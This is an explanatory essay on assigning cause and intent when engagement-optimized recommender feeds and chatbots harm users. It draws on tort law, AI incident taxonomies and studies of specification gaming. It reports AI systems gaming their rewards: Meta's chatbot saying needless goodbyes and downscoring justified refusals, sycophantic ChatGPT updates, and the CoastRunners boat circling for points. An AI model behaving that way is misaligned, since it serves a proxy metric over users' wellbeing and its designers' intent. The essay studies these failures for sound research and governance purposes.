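# Attributing intent and cause when an engagement-optimized AI product does harm

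## Optimizing for engagement, and the basic terms of blame and cause

Companies tune many AI products, from social media feeds to companion chatbots, to increase engagement, meaning measured user activity such as time spent, clicks, comments, return visits or approving ratings. When such a product harms someone, courts, investigators and engineers have to work out what caused the harm and whether anyone intended it. The usual labels are "intentional", "unintentional" and "AI-caused". None fits easily, because people choose which measure to increase, but a largely automatic process determines how the product increases it.

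In a hypothetical case, a team at a video app sets its recommendation system to increase the time people spend in the app. In the data, distressed users stay longest, especially when the feed shows them more distressing videos, so the system learns to show them more, and time spent rises. No engineer wrote a rule about distress, and no one at the company wished those users ill. One of them, a fifteen-year-old, stops sleeping and ends up in hospital. The team intended to increase time spent, but did it also intend the way the system did so? And was the harm caused by the software, the team, the manager who set the target, or the people who made the videos?

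### How a feed ranks by engagement

A platform may want satisfied users and steady advertising revenue, but nobody can trace the effect of a single post on a user's satisfaction a year later. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that platforms use engagement instead because they get feedback on every post they show. Engagement becomes the system's objective, the quantity that engineers train or tune the system to increase. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines engagement as user behaviors that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else, but that correlation can fail.

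The ranking takes only a few steps. Software cuts the pool of available posts to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, a machine-learned model estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it or share it, mostly from what similar users did with similar posts. A formula then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight for a like × probability of a like) + (weight for a comment × probability of a comment) + …

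The post with the highest score goes to the top of the feed, after some adjustments for variety. Twitter published a formula of this type in 2023, the first major platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. The code that the platform, now called X, released in January 2026 also gives negative weights to signs that a user would reject a post, though PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* notes that the documentation omits the actual values.

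The choice of weights can change which post ranks first. Suppose a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34. Post B ranks first, although it is less than half as likely to get a like. People chose the weights, while the model estimated the probabilities. The score is the same whether the comments are friendly or angry.

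Narayanan gives online advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus as a real case in which observers easily mistake the result of such a calculation for malice. Click rates are so low that the system counts an advertisement as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the data doesn't record everyone else's disgust. Narayanan attributes the pictures to the optimization of click rates, which advertisers have learned to exploit. So there is some human intent involved, but it is an intent to get clicks.

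The second part of the optimization process is the A/B test. A company gives a changed version of the product to a random group of users, keeps another group on the current version, and compares the two groups on its chosen metric. If the change raises the metric, the company usually keeps the change. A team that runs hundreds of these tests will move its product toward whatever raises the metric, even if no one on the team can explain why it does.

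The length of the test affects what it can detect. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. Narayanan points out that such long tests are rare, since companies can't wait that long to make most product decisions. Even a test of several years would miss some harms. If a feed damages public debate, for example, the damage affects both groups of users alike, so comparing them shows no difference.

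### How approval trains a chatbot

A chatbot writes its own replies, while a feed selects from things other people have made, so optimizing a chatbot for engagement affects the text itself. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes: the model writes several responses to a prompt, the company rates them using a set of reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. A reward signal may stand for correctness, safety, or whether users liked the answer.

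Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) describe such a system in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of Meta's assistant can attach a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The team trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would earn a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three chatbots that differed only in the weight on the Love reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. In live tests, the chatbot with a Love weight of 0.1 drew 9.7% more hearts than the one with a weight of 0, and the one with a weight of 0.3 drew 28% more.

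The strongest version also began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes several turns in a row. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. No one at Meta wanted a chatbot that kept ending conversations. Alignment researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not want. The repeated goodbyes were fairly harmless, but the heart predictor also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, which is more worrying. It did so because users seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to limit this, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained for hearts.

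Other Meta researchers went further and made engagement the stated goal. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked on the characters that users can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and wrote in *CharacterFlywheel* that their models "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics". They could not train a language model directly on next week's usage figures, so they trained reward models as substitutes. The main one learned from paid annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. Others predicted user behavior, such as whether the user would write back within ten minutes, and helped to pick training examples. Each new chatbot had to pass a safety review before a seven-day A/B test, typically with a tenth of traffic in each group. The researchers measured breadth (roughly, the share of days on which users were active) and depth (the amount of activity among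 those who used the product). Of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

The eighth version shows why companies run the second stage. The reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high figure, but depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. Training had pushed too hard on the substitute measure. This is a small instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The A/B test detected the error because it reduced engagement. If the version had instead raised engagement by making some users dependent on it, the same test would have counted that as an improvement.

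### Who or what is the optimizer?

Optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects for high scores on its objective, can come from model training, product testing and the targets that managers set. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes all three acting on ChatGPT in 2025. In training an update to the chatbot, OpenAI gave too much weight to conversations that users had liked. In testing, it chose the version that users preferred and returned to most, despite doubts from the team responsible for the chatbot's tone. Later that year, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of December.

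Companies can choose subtler targets than raw usage. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and gives more weight to whether people did what they came to do. But the company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to useful products. People also come back to products they find hard to stop using, and a count of returning users does not distinguish between these reasons.

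"The optimizer" may therefore be software or an organization. A team that tries twenty designs for a home screen and keeps the one people stay on longest has optimized for time spent without any machine learning. Blaming "the algorithm" in the video app example would overlook the people who chose the objective, read the test results and decided to ship.

Researchers disagree about how much those people control. Narayanan thinks that engineers have very little control over the effects of a recommendation system, because they steer something very complicated with a handful of weights. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, emphasizes that some person specified the objective of every machine learning system, so there is always a human decision to trace, even though hardly anyone ever intends the harmful output. The two positions are compatible, because a team can have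 full control over its objective and poor control over the effects. The law has long had terms for people in that situation.

### Degrees of fault

Criminal law in the United States commonly grades fault, from most to least serious, as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Tort law, the part of civil law under which an injured person can sue, uses a similar scale and adds strict liability, which requires no fault. Hilbert gives the keeper of a wild animal as the standard case of strict liability. The table applies each term to the video app.

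| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aiming at the harm | The team wants distressed users to get worse. |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the harm | An analyst proves to the team that the feed is making users ill, and the team leaves it running. |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a serious risk | The team reads a warning that the feed may be making users ill and cancels the study that would have checked. |
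| Negligence | Failing to take reasonable care | The team never asks who its heaviest users are, though a careful team would have. |
| Strict liability | Liability without proof of fault | The company pays for the hospital stay even if its testing was beyond reproach. |

American tort law counts both purpose and knowledge as intent, unlike everyday speech and some technical writing on AI. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that a company has told to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. The paper classes the harm as unintentional because the operator did not seek it, but adds that this label does not settle whether the operator is responsible. Under tort law, the later harm could count as intentional if the operator read the complaints, understood that more harassment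 was practically certain and kept the agent running, even though the operator's wishes had not changed. AI incident databases label harms by intent and by whether a human or an AI caused them, so their maintainers have to choose one definition of intent.

Having a large number of users complicates the question of what a company knew. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to about 560,000 people. We can't tell from this figure how many were already ill, or whether the chatbot made any of them worse. But with this many users, a company can be nearly sure that even a very rare harm will happen to someone, without knowing who it will be. It is contestable whether this statistical knowledge counts as knowledge of the harm to the particular person who sues.

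### Tests of cause

A party at fault is liable only if its conduct also caused the harm. The basic test is whether the conduct was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. If the fifteen-year-old would have slept normally with a feed that was not optimized for time spent, the choice of that objective is a but-for cause of the hospital stay.

In California, where many of the large platforms have their headquarters, juries decide whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would say played more than a remote or trivial part in the harm, even if there were other causes. The instruction normally includes the but-for test as well, so conduct does not qualify if the same harm would have occurred without it. In the example, a feed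 that filled the girl's nights for months could be a substantial factor, but one video that she skipped after two seconds could not. A negligent company would not escape responsibility by showing that she was already unhappy at school, because under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor stays responsible even if another person, condition or event was one too.

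Companies that run A/B tests have unusually good evidence about what a product change caused, because the comparison group shows what happens without the change. But that evidence is about averages. If the company measured sleep, a test could show that a new ranking raised sleeplessness among teenagers by 2% without showing whether a particular teenager would have slept under the old one.

### What an attribution is for

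Courts hearing tort cases, accident investigators and alignment researchers can name different causes for the same event because they have different purposes. Tort suits are civil actions that private parties bring against each other, as CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* explains, and their main aims are to compensate the injured and deter careless conduct. A court therefore needs a person or company that can pay and that could have acted otherwise. Accident investigators look for a probable cause, which explains why the accident happened in order to prevent the next one, and they assign no liability. Their inquiry can end at a missing test or a warning that reached nobody with the power to act on it. OpenAI's own review of its 2025 update is somewhat similar, since it blames no individual and ends with changes to the launch process. Alignment researchers want to repair the objective.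 When Han and colleagues traced the needless goodbyes to the Love reward, they proposed that a reply should earn that reward only if it also scored high on helpfulness. That diagnosis is complete for an engineer, but a court hearing a claim over the video app would still have to ask what the team knew about its objective, and when.

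## How AI risk and incident databases label cause and intent

Several research groups keep public databases of AI risks, meaning harms that could happen, and of AI incidents, meaning harms and near misses that someone has reported. They give entries standard labels so that people can search and count them, and some labels concern who or what caused a harm and whether it was intentional. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository as perhaps the most prominent scheme for such labels. The repository collects risks from other researchers' classification frameworks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

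### The MIT causal taxonomy

Coders give each risk exactly one label for the entity that causes it, one for intent and one for timing.

| Category | Label | Meaning | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | 38% |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk | 42% |
| | Other | The risk arises from human-AI interaction, or its cause is ambiguous or unspecified | 21% |
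| Intent | Intentional | The risk occurs due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Unintentional | The risk occurs due to an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear | about 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | 62% |
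| | Other | The risk occurs in both phases, or the source gives no clear time | 25% |

The team could label 1,480 of the 1,725 risks this way. Most of the others came with too little information or did not fit its definition of a risk.

The categories are adapted from *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted the ways an AI system could become dangerous by timing and cause. The cause could be external (deliberate human action, human error or the environment) or internal (the system becomes dangerous independently). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AI Risk Repository*, a longer paper on an earlier version of the database, that they chose this scheme because it was simple, comprehensive, well defined and often cited. They tried it on a sample of risks, changed the categories where risks did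 not fit, and repeated this over three rounds until the categories were stable.

The main change split Yampolskiy's single category of cause into entity and intent. Yampolskiy had distinguished purpose from mistake only for external causes. After the split, coders also had to label intent for AI systems, so the database can contain harms that an AI system causes intentionally.

The coders followed each source's wording and did not infer unstated intent. The shares in the table therefore show how people write about AI risks, not how often each type of harm happens. In the earlier version (1,612 risks), the most common combination was human, intentional and post-deployment (18%), followed by AI, unintentional and post-deployment (15%). So the literature most often describes people who use AI to do harm and AI systems that do harm unintentionally. Only 5% of the risks came from a human decision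 with unexpected results after deployment, and a badly chosen engagement target arguably belongs in this group.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, now shows the same labels for 988 incidents. Simon Mylius generated them automatically. The labels list AI as the main cause of 699 incidents (71%) and humans as the main cause of 281 (28%). They mark 560 as unintentional (57%) and 416 as intentional (42%).

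The label "other" is much rarer for incidents than for risks. For entity, it drops from 21% of risks to under 1% of incidents, and for intent, from about 30% to about 1%. This may be partly because a news report about an event is more specific than a line in a list of possible risks. But automatic classification may also choose a specific label where a careful person would choose "other", and the counts don't allow us to separate these explanations.

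### Coding the video app

Timing is the easiest category to code for the video app whose feed left a fifteen-year-old girl in hospital. Slattery's MIT team counts a product as deployed once end users, and not only developers, are using it, so the harm is post-deployment. That label is still open to some doubt, because the app's developers chose the feed's objective before release and kept changing the feed afterwards. The MIT team acknowledges that its timing labels simplify this kind of continuous development.

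Entity is harder to label, since a coder could defend any of the three options. "AI" fits because the software selected every video the girl saw. "Human" fits because the repository's examples of human causes include choosing poor training data, and choosing a poor objective is a similar mistake. "Other" also fits, because the 2026 paper defines it to include risks that arise from human-AI interaction. However, the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, mentions only "some other reason or ambiguous", so coders who consult different sources could choose different labels.

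The difficulty comes from the word "decision". The system ranked the distressing videos first, the team chose time spent as the objective, and someone at the company shipped the version that won the A/B test. Each could be a but-for cause of the harm. A California jury can find that several were substantial factors, but a database coder has to pick one main cause.

Because coders follow the wording of their source, the label can also depend on who wrote the report. Suppose that the team did not foresee the harm at launch, but left the feed running after an analyst proved that it was making users ill. All four of these descriptions would then be accurate:

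| Description | Entity | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| The app's recommendation system fed a girl distressing videos until she stopped sleeping. | AI | Other |
| A company tuned its feed for time spent and did not foresee that users would fall ill. | Human | Unintentional |
| A company left its feed running after an analyst proved that it was making users ill. | Human | Intentional |
| A girl fell ill after months in which she and the feed adapted to each other. | Other | Other |

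A coder who knew all of these facts would still have to settle several questions before choosing a label for intent, starting with whose goal matters. The 2024 paper refers to "an entity pursuing a goal" but does not specify which entity. The system's objective was time spent, the team may have wanted to meet a manager's target, and the company wanted advertising revenue. If the coder chooses the system, it is unclear what "expected" would mean, because the model predicted how long the girl would watch but not how well she would sleep.

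If the coder looks at the company instead, the harm counts as expected only if someone there expected it. An analyst may have expected it, while the executives who could have changed the feed never saw the analysis. The taxonomy has one label for the whole company, so the coder must either treat the analyst's knowledge as everyone's or ignore it.

The label also depends on when the harm happened. A user who fell ill before the analyst's report would count as an unintentional case, but one who fell ill a month after it would count as intentional, even though the feed had not changed. The needless goodbyes of Meta's chatbot are a smaller example. They were clearly unexpected when they first appeared, but Meta could have expected them if it had trained another chatbot on the same reward after finding the cause. Outsiders often learn what a company knew only when a lawsuit forces it to release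 documents, so a database that labels an incident from the first news reports may have to change the label years later.

Finally, the coder has to decide which outcome must be expected for a harm to count as intentional. The table above defines an intentional risk as one that occurs "due to an expected outcome". The team expected people to spend more time in the app, and the girl's illness followed from that, so on a literal reading the harm is intentional even if nobody foresaw any illness. Elsewhere, the 2024 paper describes the category as covering cases in which the risk itself is the expected outcome. This is probably the intended meaning, and it makes the harm at launch unintentional.

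### Expecting a harm and aiming at it

Even on that second reading, "expected" covers both purpose and knowledge, which the legal scale of fault separates. The label "intentional" applies both to a saboteur who tunes the feed to make users ill and to a team that would rather nobody fell ill but leaves the feed running after reading the analyst's proof.

Tort law groups them in the same way, so this isn't necessarily a flaw. But tort law requires practical certainty, while the MIT definition has no threshold. If a team recklessly ignores a warning that its feed may be making users ill, coders could reasonably disagree about whether the harm was expected.

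The missing threshold matters more when a product has very many users. If statistical knowledge is enough for intent, any harm that the company's own researchers have measured counts as intentional, including harms the company is working hard to reduce. If intent instead requires expecting harm to a particular person, hardly anything a large platform does to its users could count as intentional, because the company almost never has that knowledge.

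The label "unintentional" is just as broad. Someone who filters the database for unintentional harms will find those caused by careful but unlucky teams as well as those caused by negligent ones.

### Other ways to sort the same harm

Some researchers have tried to avoid the question of whether the harm was expected. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse means someone uses an AI system to do harm, and an accident means a system behaves in a way its designers did not intend. They argue that both categories tend to focus on the last step before the harm, and they add structural risks to cover the incentives and surroundings that made the harm likely.

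Nobody misused the video app. No one designed the feed to favor distressing videos, so in that sense the result was an accident, but the feed also did what it was optimized to do, which was increase time spent. The structural view adds the competition for viewers and the advertising revenue that led the company to choose this objective. Its weakness is that almost any harm has structural causes, and describing market pressure does not identify who could have chosen differently. The split between misuse and accident remains common. For example, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI with four types: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks.

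The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme, which Pittaras and McGregor published in 2023, focuses more on technical causes. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, coders record what the system was for (face recognition, for example), which technology it used, and which technical failure caused the harm. They also mark each label as "known" or "potential", which is useful when the only evidence is a news report. For the video app, the goal is recommending videos and the method is machine learning. The failure is harder to label because the software achieved the objective people chose for it, and the fault was in that objective.

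*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) classifies harms by how the system was being used instead of by intent. The study compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to investors. Under its codebook, a harm falls within the system's intended purpose if someone was using the system for its evident purpose, even if the harm came from errors, bias or design. Otherwise the coder records misuse and whether the organization running the system, a user or a third party was responsible. Coders do not judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because the codebook treats that as a legal question.

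Under the codebook, the video app's harm arose within its intended purpose, because the girl was using the app to watch videos and neither she nor an outsider misused it. The codebook also has separate fields for the organizations that provided and ran the system, so the company appears in the record even though the software picked the videos.

However, "intended purpose" means what the provider presents the system as being for. A video company would probably present its feed as entertainment, so the coder would write "entertainment". The record has no field for the objective the engineers set, so it would look the same whether the feed was tuned to time spent or to users' ratings of how they felt the next day.

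Reporting forms can also be less strict about picking a single cause. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD has proposed a framework in which the person filing a report can mark an AI system as either a direct cause or a contributing factor. The framework has separate options for overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. "Contributing factor" describes the feed's role better than the MIT labels do, though it doesn't show what the team knew.

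### How well coders agree

If the labels are as ambiguous as they seem in the video app example, different coders should often disagree. There is little evidence on how often coders disagree about the MIT causal labels. One reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues recommend testing whether independent users would assign the same labels to new risks, but they have not yet done so.

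Allmendinger and colleagues used AI models as their main coders and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. On 100 incidents, their main AI coder and a human coder reached 0.92 across the labels tested. Two AI coders reached 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk and 0.86 to 0.92 on which organization had provided the system, but only 0.66 to 0.84 on which one had deployed it. Both were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so some of their agreement may come from shared tendencies. None of these figures covers the choice between intended purpose and misuse. Agreement on intent could well be lower, since a news report probably contains less evidence about what a company expected than about what happened.

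The AI Incident Database offers several taxonomies at once because, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues don't treat this disagreement as a defect that better definitions would remove. No taxonomy has yet covered the whole database. They also leave open whether categories designed for future risks can be adapted to past events.

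### What coarse labels are for

Defenders of such labels usually say that they exist for sorting and counting and should not be read as verdicts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers its repository as an overview, a common frame of reference and an easy way to find relevant risks. Researchers can quickly filter for deliberate misuse, and a few disputed entries will do little damage. Following each source's wording also keeps coders from judging people they have not investigated. Sidhu and colleagues add that databases can use several taxonomies side by side, because each helps answer a different question. Legal definitions, by contrast, set people's obligations, so conflicts between them cause friction.

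This is a good defence of the labels as search terms, but Slattery and colleagues also suggest that regulators could use them to choose a response, addressing risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from the actions of AI systems through technical standards. This could mislead a regulator in the case of the video app. If a coder had labelled the harm "AI", the regulator might write a standard for the accuracy of recommendation models, which the company could meet while still maximizing time spent. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many "AI risks" require human intervention in design, development or governance. A regulator would learn more from an entry that recorded the system's objective, who chose it, and what those people knew about its effects at each date.

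## The boat-race agent and the study of misspecified objectives

In 2016, OpenAI trained an AI agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, and the agent earned high scores without finishing the race. Nobody was harmed, but the incident has a well-known entry in the AI Incident Database. The entry lists AI as the main cause and labels the incident unintentional and post-deployment, although OpenAI was only running an internal experiment. The case is useful because the people who chose the objective also explained what they had wanted.

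Most people play CoastRunners to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers trained an agent to increase its score because they assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

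### What went wrong, according to alignment researchers

Earlier that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had defined an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper described two ways a designer can write the wrong objective. Reward hacking occurs when the objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. Negative side effects occur when the objective covers one task and ignores everything else, so a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path.

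The boat is a case of reward hacking. The video app whose feed left a fifteen-year-old in hospital is closer to the vase example, because the team really did want users to spend more time on the app, and its objective left out her sleep. The formula didn't account for her health, but we can't infer from this whether the people who wrote it cared about her health.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected about 60 cases like the needless goodbyes of Meta's chatbot. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behavior to how people specified the task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They write that it is even "a good sign" for someone who is only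 testing algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve the specified objective.

A strong algorithm may find an exploit that a weaker one would miss, so a harmless objective can become harmful after an upgrade even if nobody edits it. A company that installs a much better ranking model therefore has some reason to recheck its old objective.

Krakovna and colleagues call the points in the boat race a shaping reward, meaning an extra reward for steps toward the real goal, while OpenAI describes them as the game's ordinary score. The difference affects who made the mistake. If the points were a shaping reward, the researchers designed the faulty incentive themselves, but if they were the game's score, the researchers borrowed a measure that worked tolerably well for human players, who usually want to finish anyway.

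Either way, the targets were a means to an end, and the agent could collect them forever. An example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how small such an error can be. An agent earns a large reward, M, for reaching a final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn M again. If the proxy reward also gives the agent M/20 for each step it spends at a halfway point, the agent earns more on average by staying there and never reaching the goal.

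### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, about measures that become targets, covers several different processes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

| Variant | How the proxy fails | Example in the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score | The design with the most time spent is partly the best one and partly the hardest to put down. |
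| Extremal | The usual relationship between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme values | Ten more minutes a day suggests a better feed, but ten more hours suggests a user who can't stop. |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that does not improve the goal | The team makes the next video start automatically, and time spent rises although the videos are no better. |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | Video makers post distressing clips because the feed promotes them. |

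Choosing basketball players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), is regressional because height is only partly related to skill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example from language models. If informative answers are both better and longer, a reward model may learn to favor length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. The earwax advertisements are adversarial because advertisers learned to exploit click rates.

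The boat race fits the extremal variant best. Among players who follow the course, those who hit more targets are probably also racing well, but training took the agent far outside that kind of play.

The variant of Goodhart's law matters for fault because some failures are easier to foresee than others. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the regressional variant is unavoidable when a measure is inexact, so a company that selects designs by engagement should expect some of it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

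### Choosing the best of 1,000 designs

A simple version of the regressional variant shows how much error selection can bring in. Suppose that a team tests 1,000 designs and scores each one by engagement:

score = value to the user + error

Value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41.

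The formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives an expected maximum of about 3.24 for 1,000 standard normal draws. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the adjustment for other standard deviations, which is to multiply the result by the standard deviation. The highest-scoring design therefore has an expected score of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute to the score in the same way, so each accounts for half of this expected score, about 2.3.

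If the error is compulsive use, meaning time people spend in the app without benefiting from it, the team's method selects for compulsion exactly as strongly as for value. Testing more designs increases both. With only ten, the expected winner has about 1.1 units of each.

Whether users gain overall depends on how much the compulsion hurts them. If one unit of compulsion cancels half a unit of value, the winner among 1,000 designs leaves users about 1.1 units better off than an average design. If one unit of compulsion cancels two units of value, that winner leaves them about 2.3 units worse off. The winner among ten designs would leave them only 1.1 units worse off, so in that case the more thorough search does more harm.

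The normal distribution makes this example fairly mild, because value keeps rising with the score. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the result can be much worse when very large errors are more common. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of value, value falls as the score rises among the highest-scoring options.

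A team can choose a design that increases compulsive use without anyone on the team wanting that result. But someone who understands the arithmetic of selecting for engagement, and knows that engagement includes compulsive use, can predict that the winning design will probably produce more of it than the average design. This resembles statistical knowledge, except that the prediction is about designs instead of users.

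### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when an incomplete objective is certain to do harm. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designer gives the system a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes, and the system maximizes that proxy.

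Their main theorem says that the proxy will eventually drive utility below any level one cares to name, under two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The theorem also assumes that utility, the resource constraint and the proxy are continuous, and that the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. Under these conditions, the outcome does not depend on which attributes the designer leaves out or which algorithm the system uses. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it utility does not have to collapse for every incomplete proxy.

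Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content feed as their example. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

For example, suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward the proxy, all four reach 5 and the total rises to 20. The system continues until revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and the others are 0. This maximizes the proxy, but the total falls to 14.1, below where it started. The loss stops there because a negative value uses up as much of the limit as a positive one, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would not raise the proxy further.

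Early improvement in users' lives is therefore poor evidence that a proxy is safe. A company that tested its product during the first phase would find users better off, and the harm would come later under the same objective.

The theorem assumes a fixed objective, but real companies can change theirs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can prevent the decline. At each update, the designers choose the attributes that matter most in the current situation. Every small step then improves matters, as long as the system wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than people can respond. But the designers in this model can see all the attributes, including those missing from the proxy. A company that never measures well-being cannot make these corrections. Every real objective leaves something out, so a charge of negligence would be stronger if it focused on a company's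 failure to check and revise its objective rather than on the omission itself.

### Three diagnoses of an engagement harm

The boat is an imperfect analogy for a commercial feed. The OpenAI researchers wanted the boat to finish the race and had no use for the points. A company that sells advertising, however, can earn money from every extra hour people spend in its app, so a feed that maximizes that time may be doing exactly what the company wanted.

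Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, defines reward hacking by reference to a "true objective" on which the system does worse as it pursues the proxy. Everyone agrees on the true objective for the boat, but for the video app it depends on whose objective counts. The feed failed if the objective was the users' benefit, but if it was the company's revenue, the feed succeeded by harming the users' health. Economists call harm that falls on other people a negative externality, and Amodei and colleagues compare side effects to externalities for the same reason.

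The system may also have failed to learn the objective its designers specified. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a game level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go to the end, which earned just as much reward in training. The boat is different because circling the lagoon raised the score its designers had specified.

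These possibilities call for different evidence and have different implications for intent.

| Diagnosis | Evidence that would support it | Implication for intent |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement was a poor proxy for user benefit | Staff set user benefit as the goal before launch, tried to measure it, and changed the objective when they found harm, even at a lasting cost in revenue | No one aimed at the harm. Staff may have been negligent, or reckless if they ignored warnings. |
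| Engagement was a good proxy for revenue, and users bore the cost | Staff rejected a change that they knew would protect users because it lowered engagement | The company aimed at engagement. It also had knowledge of the harm if staff were practically certain of it. |
| The system learned a different goal from the one specified | The harmful behavior continues in situations where it does not raise the objective | No one aimed at the behavior or the harm. The main question is whether staff tested the system adequately. |

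Engineers can test for a different learned goal by changing the system's surroundings, as the coin experiment did. If the feed shows distressing videos even to users who leave sooner when they see them, the goal of increasing time spent does not by itself explain the behavior. The cause could still be an ordinary prediction error, so engineers would have to check whether the pattern persists when the system has good data about those users.

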